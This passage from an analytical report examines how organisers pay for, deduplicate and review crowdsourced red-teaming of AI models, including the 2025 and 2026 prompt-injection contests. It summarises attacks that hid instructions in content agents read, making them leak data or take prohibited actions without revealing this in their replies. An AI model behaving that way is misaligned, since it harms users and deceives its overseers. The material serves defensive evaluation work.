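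If a bounty pays $500 and a report has a 40% chance of being valid and a 50% chance of being first, the expected payment is $500 × 0.4 × 0.5 = $100. If the report takes six hours, that is about $17 an hour. On average, a student who would otherwise earn $12 an hour comes out $28 ahead, while a security consultant who charges $100 an hour loses $500.

The organiser can raise a contributor's expected payment without raising the reward. Suppose better instructions and an example report raise the chance that a report is valid from 40% to 80%. The expected payment doubles to $200, as it would if the reward rose to $1,000, but the organiser still pays $500 for each finding and its staff read fewer invalid reports. Quickly telling contributors which weaknesses others have already reported has a similar effect, because they stop spending time on reports that can't earn anything.

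The average also doesn't show that four in five submissions in the example earn nothing. A contributor who spends 60 hours on ten such reports still has about an 11% chance of earning nothing if the outcomes are independent. People with a steady salary can bear that risk more easily than people who need the money this month. An organiser that wants carers or patients with rare diseases to test its bot should therefore pay them for their time, even if it pays security professionals by result.

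### When a bigger crowd helps

A fixed prize is worth less to each entrant as more people enter. If *n* equally able people compete for a prize *V*, each can expect to win *V*/*n* on average. For a $10,000 prize, that is $1,000 with ten entrants and $100 with 100. Someone who values an hour at $20 would be willing to work up to 50 hours in the small contest but only five in the large one.

The organiser can get the same 500 hours of work from ten people working for 50 hours each or 100 people working for five. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If five hours give each of the 100 entrants a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and the large contest is better. But if the problem needs long, patient work and five hours give each entrant only a 0.1% chance, the large contest's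 chance of success falls to about 10%.

A large crowd does better when success depends on someone having an unusual idea, and worse when it depends mainly on sustained effort. Terwiesch and Xu argued this in a 2008 theoretical paper, and in 2011 Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani found the same pattern in data from software contests. Adding competitors reduced effort, but it also raised the chance of an exceptional answer on problems where nobody knew which approach would work.

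Red-teaming involves both kinds of problem. A carer may need only one odd idea to get a first bad answer about doses, but showing that the failure recurs across a class of questions takes hours of routine testing. The company could therefore open the search for failures to everyone, then pay a few successful contributors by the hour to test how far each weakness extends.

The company can also reduce the rivalry by paying for each distinct weakness. In a contest with one prize, every entrant lowers everyone else's chances. When the company pays per weakness, two people who find different ones both earn the full reward, and a new entrant harms the others only by finding the same weakness first.

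### Why contributors leave older programmes

Standing bounties have to keep people interested, a problem that a weekend contest avoids. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs them for companies, and recorded each reward and its date up to February 2016.

In most programmes, discoveries surged within weeks of launch, then declined over a long period. On average, the discovery rate fell in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch, so a programme gets about 40% as many discoveries in week ten as in week one, and about a fifth as many per week after a year. The exceptions included Twitter's programme, which kept a nearly constant rate, and that of the Russian social network VKontakte, which peaked months after launch.

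Maillart and colleagues attribute the decline to the limits of each contributor's skills and habits of thought, which expose some bugs and miss others. After reporting the bugs they are suited to find, a contributor finds the next one much harder. Rewards for later bugs were higher on average, but not by enough to make up for the difficulty. Within a single programme, the total a contributor had earned by the *k*th bug grew as *k*^1.40, while the share of contributors who got that far shrank as *k*^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as *k*^−0.45, so by the tenth bug it is about 35% of its value at the first. When the researchers combined all the programmes, the same measure rose slowly, as *k*^0.19, so contributors did better by moving to another programme.

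Contributors moved to new programmes in particular. For each additional programme that opened in a month, existing programmes received about 1.2 fewer reports each. Higher rewards at the new programmes also seemed to draw contributors away, but this result was statistically weak and appeared in only one version of the analysis.

The researchers estimated that the loss shrank with a programme's age and disappeared at roughly 16 to 22 months, although they had expected the oldest programmes to lose the most. Old programmes probably lost less partly because they received few reports anyway.

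Doubling the number of contributors to a bug bounty programme was associated with slightly more than twice as many bugs found. This is a correlation, and people may have joined the programmes where bugs were plentiful. Still, Maillart and colleagues advise organisers to spend on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have done well. They criticise Uber for presenting its bounty as a way to pick security staff, because people who don't expect a job offer may lose interest.

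Their other main suggestion is to recreate the excitement of a launch. An organiser can publicise a major update, when new faults are most likely, and briefly raise rewards. It can lower them again when staff have too many reports to read.

These findings concern ordinary software from a decade ago. A language model may run out of easily found weaknesses more slowly, since its owner often can't remove one completely and a slightly different prompt may work again. Companies also replace their models every few months, and each replacement is a natural time for a relaunch. The health chatbot's owner could run a two-week campaign with higher rewards around each new version and pay less in between.

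### The agent contest of March and April 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a contest that combined several forms of payment. It ran on Gray Swan's website from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The institute sponsored it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Contributors attacked AI agents built on 22 models from eight developers, without knowing which model was behind each one. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios by hand. Each scenario gave the agent a job and simulated tools, such as a medical records system or an online shop, and gave the attacker a harmful goal with a detailed test of success. The goals were to make the agent leak private information, adopt aims that conflicted with its safety rules, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. The organisers released the scenarios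 in four weekly waves, which gave contributors a fresh start each week instead of a single launch followed by a decline.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29. Contributors got every model to violate its policies repeatedly, on every kind of behaviour the contest targeted.

The $171,800 prize pool rewarded contributors for their total number of successful breaks, for further achievements in quantity and speed, and for being first to break a target. Several leaderboards gave people with different skills something to aim for. An automated judge assessed each attempt quickly, so contributors could see what had failed and adjust. They could appeal its decisions to experts at the British and American government institutes.

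The prizes created conflicting incentives. Contributors who wanted volume did best by reusing an attack that worked. Many seem to have done so, because the researchers found clusters of nearly identical attacks that had succeeded on at least five behaviours and at least two models. Contributors seeking volume also had reason to choose indirect attacks, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. These succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat. The first-break prizes countered this tendency by making an unbroken target worth more than another success on an easy one.

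The appeals were also biased, because contributors had reason to contest only the mistakes that denied them a success. Human review would have corrected wrongful rejections far more often than wrongful awards. When the organisers later built a test set from the results, they first checked the attacks with a stricter automated judge.

Dividing the prize pool by the totals gives some strikingly low prices:

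- About 10 cents per attempt
- About $2.80 per success
- About $86 per entrant

Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 cost between $1.50 and $1.90 per conversation. An attempt in the 2025 contest wasn't always a whole conversation, so the price per attempt isn't strictly comparable with the price per conversation. But much of the difference is because a contest pays nothing for most failed attempts.

The price per success is also based on a count that includes every reuse of an attack. For the test set, the organisers kept at most five attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, 4,700 in all, or about $37 of prize money per attack kept. Most of the other successes weren't necessarily mistakes, since the limit would have excluded many good attacks, but an organiser that wants variety should compare prices per attack kept.

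These figures exclude the cost of writing the scenarios, building the simulated tools, running the website, judging the attempts and paying the officials who heard appeals. They also exclude the computing for 1.8 million attempts, which at five cents each would have cost $90,000, more than half the prize money.

The contributors' unpaid time is missing as well. The average of $86 is also a poor guide to what a typical person received. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the top 50 entrants accounted for about 88% of activity. If the 50 busiest people in the 2025 contest had taken the same share of the money, they would have received about $3,000 each and everyone else less than $11.

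### What the company bounties pay for

OpenAI runs three bounties that together show how scope, price and admission are related. Its safety bounty, open since March 2026, accepts reports that an agent can be hijacked, that an agent performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, that a model reveals proprietary information about its reasoning, or that someone can evade an account ban. OpenAI pays nothing for jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. SecurityWeek reported a maximum payment of $7,500, for serious, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommendations for a fix. OpenAI reserves the right to decide the amount.

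The Bio Bounty pays for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a whole set of protected biology questions, which the safety bounty excludes. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000, moved the programme to its newer model, GPT-5.6, and set an end date for testing on GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026). It may pay smaller sums for partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

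OpenAI increased its rewards for conventional security flaws in November 2026. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports a new maximum of nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. According to the German news item *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026), a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for quality, loyalty and special campaigns make up the rest of the maximum.

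| OpenAI programme | Pays for | Top payment | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bounty | Agent hijacking, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 (March 2026) | Anyone may apply |
| Bio Bounty | A universal jailbreak on a fixed set of biology questions | $50,000 (July 2026) | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Security bounty | Conventional security flaws | About $172,000 with bonuses (November 2026) | The public |

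These are maximums, and only exceptional reports earn the largest sums. A contributor using the formula should enter the payment for the kind of flaw they expect to find, not the top figure.

The gap between the top rewards, $30,000 for a security flaw and $7,500 for a safety flaw, could still affect where skilled people spend their time. Someone equally good at finding both would earn more by looking for the security flaw unless the safety flaw were at least four times as easy to find. OpenAI may have good reasons for the difference, since a security breach can expose every customer at once. But a shortage of serious safety reports would not prove that its agents are safe.

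OpenAI's November changes follow half of Maillart and colleagues' advice. According to Schock, the company will run limited campaigns that pay more for flaws in new features, which is close to their idea of repeating a launch. It also introduced a five-level loyalty scheme that rewards people for staying. Maillart and colleagues would rather spend that money on newcomers, although a company may reasonably value contributors whose reports it trusts.

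OpenAI is also paying for outside expertise through a security "sprint", announced on 2 November, in which researchers from the firm Cathedral will work beside its own staff, using OpenAI's models to attack its systems (OpenAI). A company that hires outside researchers on contract can choose what they examine, including dull areas where bounty hunters expect to find little.

### Second accounts and shared accounts

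When accounts are free, a contributor can win more than one ranked prize by splitting work between accounts. Zanolini and Le give the example of a contest that pays $600 for first place and $400 for second. Alice has ten points and Carol has four. If Alice divides her work equally between two accounts, each has five points and she takes both prizes. Alice gets $1,000 instead of $600, and Carol loses the $400 she would have won.

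Zanolini and Le then tested the trick on the public record of a 2026 contest to speed up a method for protecting Bitcoin against quantum computers. The contest had a $20,000 budget, with ranked prizes in two periods and a $6,000 pot shared equally among everyone who improved the best result by at least 3%. In the part of the contest they could reconstruct, using two accounts would have raised the second-period winner's payout from $6,000 to $9,600. The largest possible gain, $4,167, would have come from also claiming extra shares of the pot. They don't suggest that anyone did this.

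Ranked prizes can also reward people for combining accounts. In the same reconstruction, two contestants who pooled their work under one name could have gained $3,286 between them. An organiser may not want to forbid this, because real teams can do better work than individuals. The Netflix Prize, for example, went to an alliance that had absorbed two rival teams. The organiser can announce beforehand whether teams are allowed and how they must register.

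Zanolini and Le recommend paying for each step by the amount of progress it adds, at prices fixed in advance. If raising a score from 4 to 9 is worth $500 and raising it from 9 to 14 is worth another $500, a contributor who raises it from 4 to 14 earns $1,000 whether she submits the work under one name or two. They prove that, when scores are exact and each payment depends only on where a step starts and ends, only this kind of rule ensures that nobody gains by splitting a step or merging several.

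Red-teaming has no single score to improve, so the rule doesn't transfer directly. The nearest equivalent is a fixed price for each distinct finding, so that opening a second account earns a contributor nothing extra. Contributors could still gain by splitting one finding into several reports, as they could under the $50 tier at DEF CON. The organiser's staff therefore have to judge whether two reports describe the same weakness, a judgement that Zanolini and Le's contests are designed to avoid.

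Most organisers have staff who can judge submissions, and they can check identities before they pay. Zanolini and Le acknowledge that a sponsor with those powers faces a different problem from the one they study. They also examined a contest for faster AI software that allows one account per person. A loyalty scheme may discourage contributors from spreading findings over several accounts, because they climb more slowly in each. But it encourages pooling, because friends who report through one account would reach the higher levels sooner.

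Some organisers may want to pay a bonus to people whose earlier ideas made a later finding possible. This gives contributors a reason to credit a second account of their own. Zanolini and Le prove that if an organiser can't distinguish honest credit from fake credit, and wants neither to reward fakes nor to punish honesty, the bonus can't exceed the cost of faking credit, so it must be zero when faking costs nothing.

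### Paying for luck

A contributor can also exploit a test that sometimes gives the wrong answer. In one of Zanolini and Le's experiments, a program accepted a change to training code if the resulting model scored better in a single run. They submitted a change that only renamed a variable, which couldn't improve the model. The program accepted it eight times out of 20.

In a simulated contest with a $20,000 budget, one entrant submitted 100 useless changes. If the organiser based payment on the same runs that decided acceptance, that entrant received $16,707 on average. If the organiser measured each accepted change again and based payment on the new result, the average fell to $6,172. A fee of about $62 per submission removed the profit, but honest contestants also paid about $124 each in fees out of roughly $1,005 in earnings. The fee didn't stop entrants who made the results of their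 useless changes unusually erratic. With twice the expected variation, they still received about $10,000.

Language models create the same opportunity. Suppose a prompt gets the health bot to change a dose in 2% of conversations, and the company pays $500 if it works on a single replay. Each submission is worth $10 on average. A contributor who can resubmit freely under new names will eventually be paid, even if the rules require the failure to be much more frequent. A $10 submission fee would remove the expected profit, but it would also turn away patients with true reports. The company could instead limit resubmissions and base payment on its own repeated tests of the prompt.

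### Withheld discoveries

A reward that rises over time gives people a reason to wait. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by Ozment in which the reward for a bug starts low and climbs steadily until somebody reports it. Only the first reporter earns anything, so each contributor weighs a higher reward against the risk that someone else will report the bug first.

Suppose the reward is now *R* and will rise by *e* next week, and the chance that someone else reports the flaw in the meantime is *h*. Waiting a week gives a higher expected reward if (1 − *h*)(*R* + *e*) is greater than *R*. With a $1,000 reward rising by $50 a week, that holds when *h* is below about 5%. Contributors are therefore most likely to hold back the unusual flaws they think nobody else will find, which are the ones the organiser most needs.

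A sudden increase gives contributors a stronger reason to delay reporting. OpenAI quadrupled its rewards in November 2026, according to Schock. Anyone who had known this a month ahead would have gained by waiting, unless the chance of someone else reporting the flaw first was above 75%. OpenAI reduced the problem by paying the difference to people who had reported a flaw in the previous 30 days. If contributors expect the same treatment next time, they have no reason to wait for an increase within the next month, but they would still have a reason to wait for a later one.

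Contests also give contributors reasons to delay submitting attacks. In the 2025 agent contest, attacks that worked on the most resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, so a good attack could earn money again when the organisers added a new target. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 model late, and they warn that this may have inflated its measured attack success rate. Prizes for speed encourage contributors to use an attack immediately, but they don't stop someone from saving it for next year's contest.

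Contributors may also sell a discovery to someone who wants to exploit it. An organiser can rarely outbid every criminal, but Maillart and colleagues think it can compete by being quick and predictable. They compare this with Apple, which drew people away from pirated music by making legal songs cheap and easy to download. For the health chatbot, that would mean a short submission form, a published price list, a decision within days and payment soon afterwards.

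## Handling duplicate findings

If the health chatbot's owner publishes a price for each finding, its staff have to decide when two submissions are the same finding. Suppose a woman reports that the bot told her to halve her father's tablet, and a man reports that it told him to skip a dose of his daughter's medicine. The conversations have almost no wording in common. But if the bot tends to break its dosing rule when users ask about someone else, both reports reveal the same weakness, and both contributors expect to be paid for it.

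### Four levels of sameness

Two submissions can be the same at any of four levels:

- Identical text: the prompts match character for character.
- Near-identical text: one prompt is a light edit of the other, such as the same sentence with a different medicine.
- The same underlying weakness: the prompts read differently, but the bot fails for the same reason.
- The same weakness in several companies' models: a prompt that defeats this bot also defeats others, because the models behind them share a fault.

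Software can reliably find identical prompts by calculating a short code, called a hash, from each one and looking for matches. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single comma changes it.

To find near-identical prompts, a program turns each prompt into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar texts get similar lists, and scores how closely each pair of lists matches. Somebody has to choose the score at which two prompts count as the same. A question about 5 mg of a drug and one about 50 mg may score as nearly identical, although only one of the answers would be dangerous.

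Deciding whether two failures have the same cause takes judgement. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google does this for ordinary software. Google's engineers assess each report and pass any problems they find to the responsible product teams. Most reports produce no bugs, but some produce several. The engineers mark two bugs as duplicates if they trace them to the same underlying problem.

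With ordinary software, engineers can often find the faulty code and see that one repair would fix both bugs, but the chatbot's owner may have no such code to examine. The owner could repair the bot for questions about fathers, then rerun the report about the daughter many times to see whether that failure has gone too. But this test can only happen after the repair, and contributors want a decision within days. The owner therefore needs a working definition of a duplicate, such as two reports in which the bot broke the same written rule in the same kind of situation.

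A program can also test whether a weakness extends to other companies' models by running the same prompt on each. Finding out whether someone has already reported the weakness elsewhere is harder, because each company keeps its own records.

### How many attacks did the 2026 contest find?

The number of findings a programme reports depends on the level at which the organiser removes duplicates. For example, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) published counts at more than one level for a prompt-injection contest.

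Gray Swan ran the contest over three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 contributors attacked AI agents built on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer screen. The agent was doing an ordinary job for a user, and the contributor controlled one thing it would read, such as a message or a web page. To succeed, the contributor usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without any sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. In most scenarios a program checked the action and a language model scored the reply.

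Contributors could try an attack, look at the result, and ask for judging only if they thought it had worked. After removing exact duplicates by hashing, the organisers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. So 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. With four pilot scenarios excluded, the attack success rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

The hashing compared only attempts on the same model in the same scenario, so one text pasted into ten scenarios on five models could still count as 50 attempts. An attempt with one changed word also counted as new.

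The 50 busiest entrants had roughly 150 successes each, compared with two or three for each of the other 414.

Dziemian and colleagues then looked for successful attacks that were nearly identical. They linked any two attacks whose texts had a similarity score above 0.8 (the maximum is 1) and grouped all the attacks that these links connected. Five groups spanned at least three scenarios each. The largest contained 63 attacks, all from one person, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three more groups, with 35 attacks between them, also came from one person each. The 19 attacks in the remaining group came from nine people.

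Four people produced the 98 successes, each by reusing a template. An organiser would have made 98 payments if paying per success but only four if paying per template, and neither is obviously right. The largest group contained little variety of method, but it showed that one method worked in 21 different situations. The DEF CON judges had to ask for this kind of evidence of a systematic flaw.

A known weakness of grouping by links is that if attack A resembles B, and B resembles C, all three end up together even if A and C have little in common. Raising the similarity score required for a link would split some groups, and lowering it would merge others.

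The researchers also used language models to label the attempts by strategy, and reduced the labels to 27. Attempts had about four labels on average, so two attempts could share some strategies and differ in others. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a contributor who always used one strategy could distort the success rates for strategies. They write that the right way to remove such duplicates is unclear, and left them in.

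Successes against every model in the contest rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of slowing down. In the bug bounties that Maillart and colleagues studied, discoveries usually declined after the first few weeks. The models may have had many more weaknesses than a website does. But contributors could also have kept the count rising by rewording attacks that already worked, and Dziemian and colleagues suspect that this explains why successes against some models suddenly sped up. Charting distinct weaknesses over time would help to separate the two explanations, but it requires deciding which attacks exploit the same weakness, and nobody knew how to do that.

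### Who gets paid for a duplicate

Contributors to bug bounties often report the same bug. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30 to 40% of submissions. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, found lower rates for two web browsers. Duplicates made up 15% of 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the project behind Google Chrome, and 21% of 6,066 on Firefox. The browser figures include reports from the browsers' own staff and leave out repeat reports by the same person, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2022 estimate.

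Some duplication is unavoidable in thorough testing. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which participants looked for seven vulnerabilities in a sample of code. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the participants would together have found them all 95% of the time. In a group like that, many people will find the easier flaws before someone finds the last one.

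An organiser has three main ways to pay when several people report the same flaw. The usual one is to pay only the first person to report it. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) argues that the resulting race often produces reports without essential details, and that refusing to pay for duplicates discourages detailed reports. Someone who spends an extra day testing 20 wordings of a question may lose the whole reward to someone who submits only one wording.

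This rule encourages secrecy mainly before submission, because contributors have less to lose from sharing a method afterwards. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 bounty hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, and 22 said hunters share information with one another despite competing for the same rewards.

The greater harm may be to contributors' goodwill. In a survey of 159 hunters by the same researchers, duplicates ranked near the top of 16 challenges. A contributor usually can't see the earlier report, so "duplicate" can sound like an excuse not to pay, and five of the interviewees suspected that companies tricked hunters out of rewards. Four said it reassured them when a company added them to the original report, even without a reward. The chatbot's owner could do the same at almost no cost, and show each later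 reporter the date and a short summary of the first report. It could also repair weaknesses quickly, since six interviewees blamed slow repairs for duplicates.

Duplicate reports also affect the people who review them. In interviews for *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), maintainers described four or five people reporting the same bug at once, and more reports arriving after they had dealt with it. One had received two reports of the same real vulnerability, one better than the other. The reward went to the first valid report the maintainers reviewed, which seemed unfair to the person who wrote the better one. Even so, the maintainers as a group ranked duplicates only sixth among their challenges.

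A second option is to share the reward. Laszka and colleagues collected the rules of 111 programmes on the bounty website HackerOne and found that they may give later reporters part of the reward. Suppose the chatbot's owner divides $500 among everyone who reports a weakness within a week of the first report. Someone who reports it a day late still earns something, so contributors have less reason to rush or feel resentful. But they have more reason to keep findings from each other, because anyone they tell during that week can claim a share. The rule also rewards contributors for having friends submit the same finding. If two people report a weakness, each gets $250, but if one of them has a friend send in a third report, the pair get $333 between them. A small fixed payment to the next two or three independent reporters would limit the cost, but contributors would still be tempted to recruit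 friends.

The third option is to reward better evidence, whoever supplies it. Google's reviewers already adjust rewards for the quality of a report, according to Wang, Banchio and colleagues, and an organiser could extend this to duplicates. For example, the chatbot's owner could pay $50 for the first example of a weakness and $450 for the first adequate proof that it recurs. One person could earn both, but a patient who happens to get a bad answer could take the $50 and leave the testing to someone with more time.

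This reduces the damage from haste, because a quick, thin report no longer uses up the whole reward, and it gives later contributors a reason to add to what is known. But the first reporter may hold back a promising example until the proof is ready, and staff have to decide when the proof is good enough. If the company wants others to take over the testing, it has to tell them about the weakness before fixing it, which limits the arrangement to contributors it trusts.

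An organiser might prefer to discourage duplicates, for example by charging contributors who submit them. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical study of bounties, finds that policies that reduce duplicates more effectively can leave a company worse off. The hackers in the study can choose to attack the company instead of helping it, so the result may not apply to patients testing a chatbot. But a fee would still deter honest people who can't know whether they are the first to report a problem, so some new findings would go unreported.

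### What duplicates reveal

Atefi and colleagues use repeat reports of a known weakness to measure how hard it is to find. If five people working separately report the same weakness within a week, an attacker could probably find it too, so the company should repair it before an equally serious weakness that only one person has found.

In the browser data, rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after the first report, then continued at a low rate for a long time. Atefi and colleagues conclude that some flaws are quick to find and others may stay hidden for years. The chance of rediscovery also varied with the type of flaw and the part of the browser.

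To use duplicates this way, the chatbot's owner should count the people who submitted them rather than the prompts. In the prompt-injection contest, the 19 similar attacks from nine people are evidence that more than one person would think of the same template, while the 63 from one contributor are not. For each weakness, staff can record who reported it, when, and whether they seem to have worked independently. They should also keep the results of exact repeats, which help measure how often an intermittent failure happens.

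### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Duplicates can also help an organiser estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two groups test the health chatbot without contact with each other. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 flaws appear on both lists. The first group had therefore already found 12 of the second group's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all the flaws, its 40 are 40% of the total, so the total is 100:

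estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the groups have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 42 that nobody has found.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap, and so on how staff decide what counts as the same weakness. Matching 15 pairs instead of 12 lowers the estimated total to 80, with 25 unseen, while matching only 10 raises it to 120, with 60 unseen. An organiser should publish the matching rule with the estimate and recalculate it under at least one stricter and one looser rule.

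A second method, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next valid report will describe something new. It is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and it needs only two counts:

chance that the next report is new ≈ flaws reported exactly once / all valid reports

Suppose the company has 200 valid reports, and 20 of them each describe a flaw that no other report covers. A report picked at random has a 10% chance of being one of those 20, so the next report should also have about a 10% chance of describing a new flaw. If each review takes half an hour, staff will spend about five hours for each new flaw. The company can compare the cost of that time with the cost of recruiting different people.

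*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested capture–recapture on data from a Chinese platform where people try out apps and report bugs. The 218 tasks averaged 213 reports and 26 distinct bugs each. The researchers treated each batch of eight reports as a new catch and updated the estimated total number of bugs as reports came in.

When a tenth of a task's reports had arrived, the median estimate was 29% below the number of bugs eventually found. By the halfway point, it was 4% below. The researchers also simulated closing each task once the estimate had stopped changing and suggested that no bugs were left. This eliminated a median of about 30% of the reports, and in the median task, testers had already found all the bugs by then. These results are encouraging, but the researchers took the bugs found by the real closing date as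 the true total, so the results don't account for bugs that nobody found.

### Three sources of error

Easy flaws tend to appear on both groups' lists and hard ones on neither, which makes the capture–recapture total too low. Suppose the chatbot has 200 flaws, 30 of them easy and 170 hard, and each group finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each list then has 41 flaws, with about 21 in common. The formula gives about 80, less than half the real number.

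Wang, Yang and colleagues got their best results from a version of the method that allows for differences between bugs and between workers. In one of their worked examples, testers had recorded 22 sightings of 12 bugs, seven of them seen only once. A version that treats all bugs as equally easy to find gives an estimate of about 18 bugs in total, and theirs gives 24. By the Good–Turing formula, there is a 7 in 22 chance, or 32%, that the next sighting will be of a new bug.

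The Good–Turing estimate works even when some flaws are harder to find than others. But in that case, a low chance that the next report will reveal a new flaw doesn't mean that few flaws remain, because hundreds of obscure flaws could together account for only 5% of reports. The estimate also applies only to reports from similar people, so a 5% chance among security professionals is little guide to what pharmacists would find.

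Copying makes both estimates too low, because it creates overlap unrelated to how easy a flaw is to find. In the earlier example, suppose the second group learned of six of the 12 shared flaws from a post by the first group. Without those six, the second group would have found 24 flaws, six of them shared, and the estimated total would be 40 × 24 / 6 = 160 instead of 100. Copying is hard to prevent in an open programme. One hunter told Akgul and colleagues that after someone publishes an attack, everyone tries it on other programmes.

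Paying only the first reporter usually has the opposite effect. Contributors don't report flaws they think others have already found, and two of the hunters in Akgul and colleagues' study said they avoided popular ones. Suppose the two groups found 40 and 30 flaws with 12 in common, but the second group left out six of those 12 because it assumed they were known. The company would again see lists of 40 and 24 with six in common, and would estimate 160 flaws instead of the 100 that complete lists would give. Missing duplicates also make the Good–Turing chance too high, because flaws that several people know about appear to have a single finder.

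Quick repairs also reduce the number of duplicates, as does a public board of findings like the one McGregor and colleagues proposed after DEF CON 2024. Both help contributors, but they make the remaining duplicates a poor basis for estimating the total number of flaws. Comparing groups with different skills causes a similar error. Atefi and colleagues found that browser companies' staff and outside hunters reported significantly different types of flaw, so comparing their lists could show too little overlap and give too high a total.

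An organiser can't assume that these errors cancel out. The chatbot's owner could get a better estimate by starting with a week in which it makes no repairs, assigns people at random to two groups, and asks each group to keep its findings private. It would pay each group for every distinct flaw it found, whatever the other group reported. This costs more because the company pays twice for flaws that both groups find, but the estimate depends on counting those flaws. Random assignment and full payment would deal with most of the problems, but some flaws would still be harder to find than others, so the estimate would more likely be too low than too high.

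### One flaw, several companies

A weakness can also affect models from several companies. Dziemian and colleagues ran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models in the contest and two others. Of the 44 attacks in the sample that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, between 44 and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers ran each attack only once per model, so a failure doesn't prove that a model was immune.

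A report about a resistant model may therefore be urgent for every other developer. The contest's organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. A company may still not learn of an attack on a rival's closed model that would also work on its own, unless an institute passes it on. The organisers also used the results to decide what to publish, releasing 95 attacks that had worked on the Qwen model but on no company's closed model.

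Outside such contests, the person who finds a shared flaw usually has to tell each company separately. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting system described in their June 2026 paper, to reduce this work. Of the 12 existing systems they surveyed, eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients didn't pass on reports by default. The forms collected different information and classified harm in different ways, and one had seven fields while another had 53. Most didn't collect details that developers need to repair a flaw, such as the model's version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product.

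Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security bodies and universities. Some were red-teamers, who tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had found. Contributors wanted a short form, while recipients wanted more detail. The form has six required fields and shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. It then produces a standard report that software can read, which the contributor can send to several developers, security coordinators and public databases at once. Contributors who would rather send the report themselves can download it without the system storing or sending it.

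Sending one report to many recipients saves the contributor from entering the same details repeatedly, and a common format should make duplicates easier for recipients to spot. But sharing the report widely also reveals an unfixed flaw to more people, so the contributor has to choose recipients carefully.

A standard report doesn't determine who pays. If a contributor sends one flaw to five developers, the report might be the first that three of them receive and a duplicate for the other two, and each company decides for itself what counts as the same weakness. The health chatbot's owner would face this problem if a flaw came from the model it rents from another company. It could agree with that company beforehand which of them pays, and tell contributors in the rules.

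## Checking submissions and interpreting the totals

The health chatbot's owner has decided whom to pay when more than one contributor reports the same flaw. Its staff still have to decide which submissions count as findings and what they can conclude about the bot from the number of findings.

### The order of review

A full review has seven steps:

- Completeness: the contributor has sent the whole transcript, the date, the bot's version, the rule that the bot broke and the result of every repeat, including those where the bot behaved well.
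- Scope: the report concerns the right system and a rule that the programme covers.
- Duplication: nobody has already reported the same weakness.
- Reproduction: staff rerun the attack and see how often it works.
- Severity: someone who knows the subject, here a pharmacist, judges how much harm the failure could do.
- Decision: the company pays, rejects the report or asks for more evidence.
- Appeal: a contributor who disagrees can ask a different person to look again.

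A web form can handle most of the completeness check. Posts on the blog of curl, a free program that much other software uses to transfer data, are a useful guide to what the form should ask for. According to these posts, which include *Scrutinize our assessments*, reporters should name the version they tested, attach a script that reproduces the fault and open with a short explanation in their own words. A reporter who can't write that explanation doesn't understand the problem well enough to report it.

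The steps are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so that a pharmacist reviews only reports that have passed the quick checks. Suppose the company receives 1,000 submissions.

| Step | Reports entering | Minutes each | Staff hours | Reports removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1,000 | 0 (automatic) | 0 | 300 |
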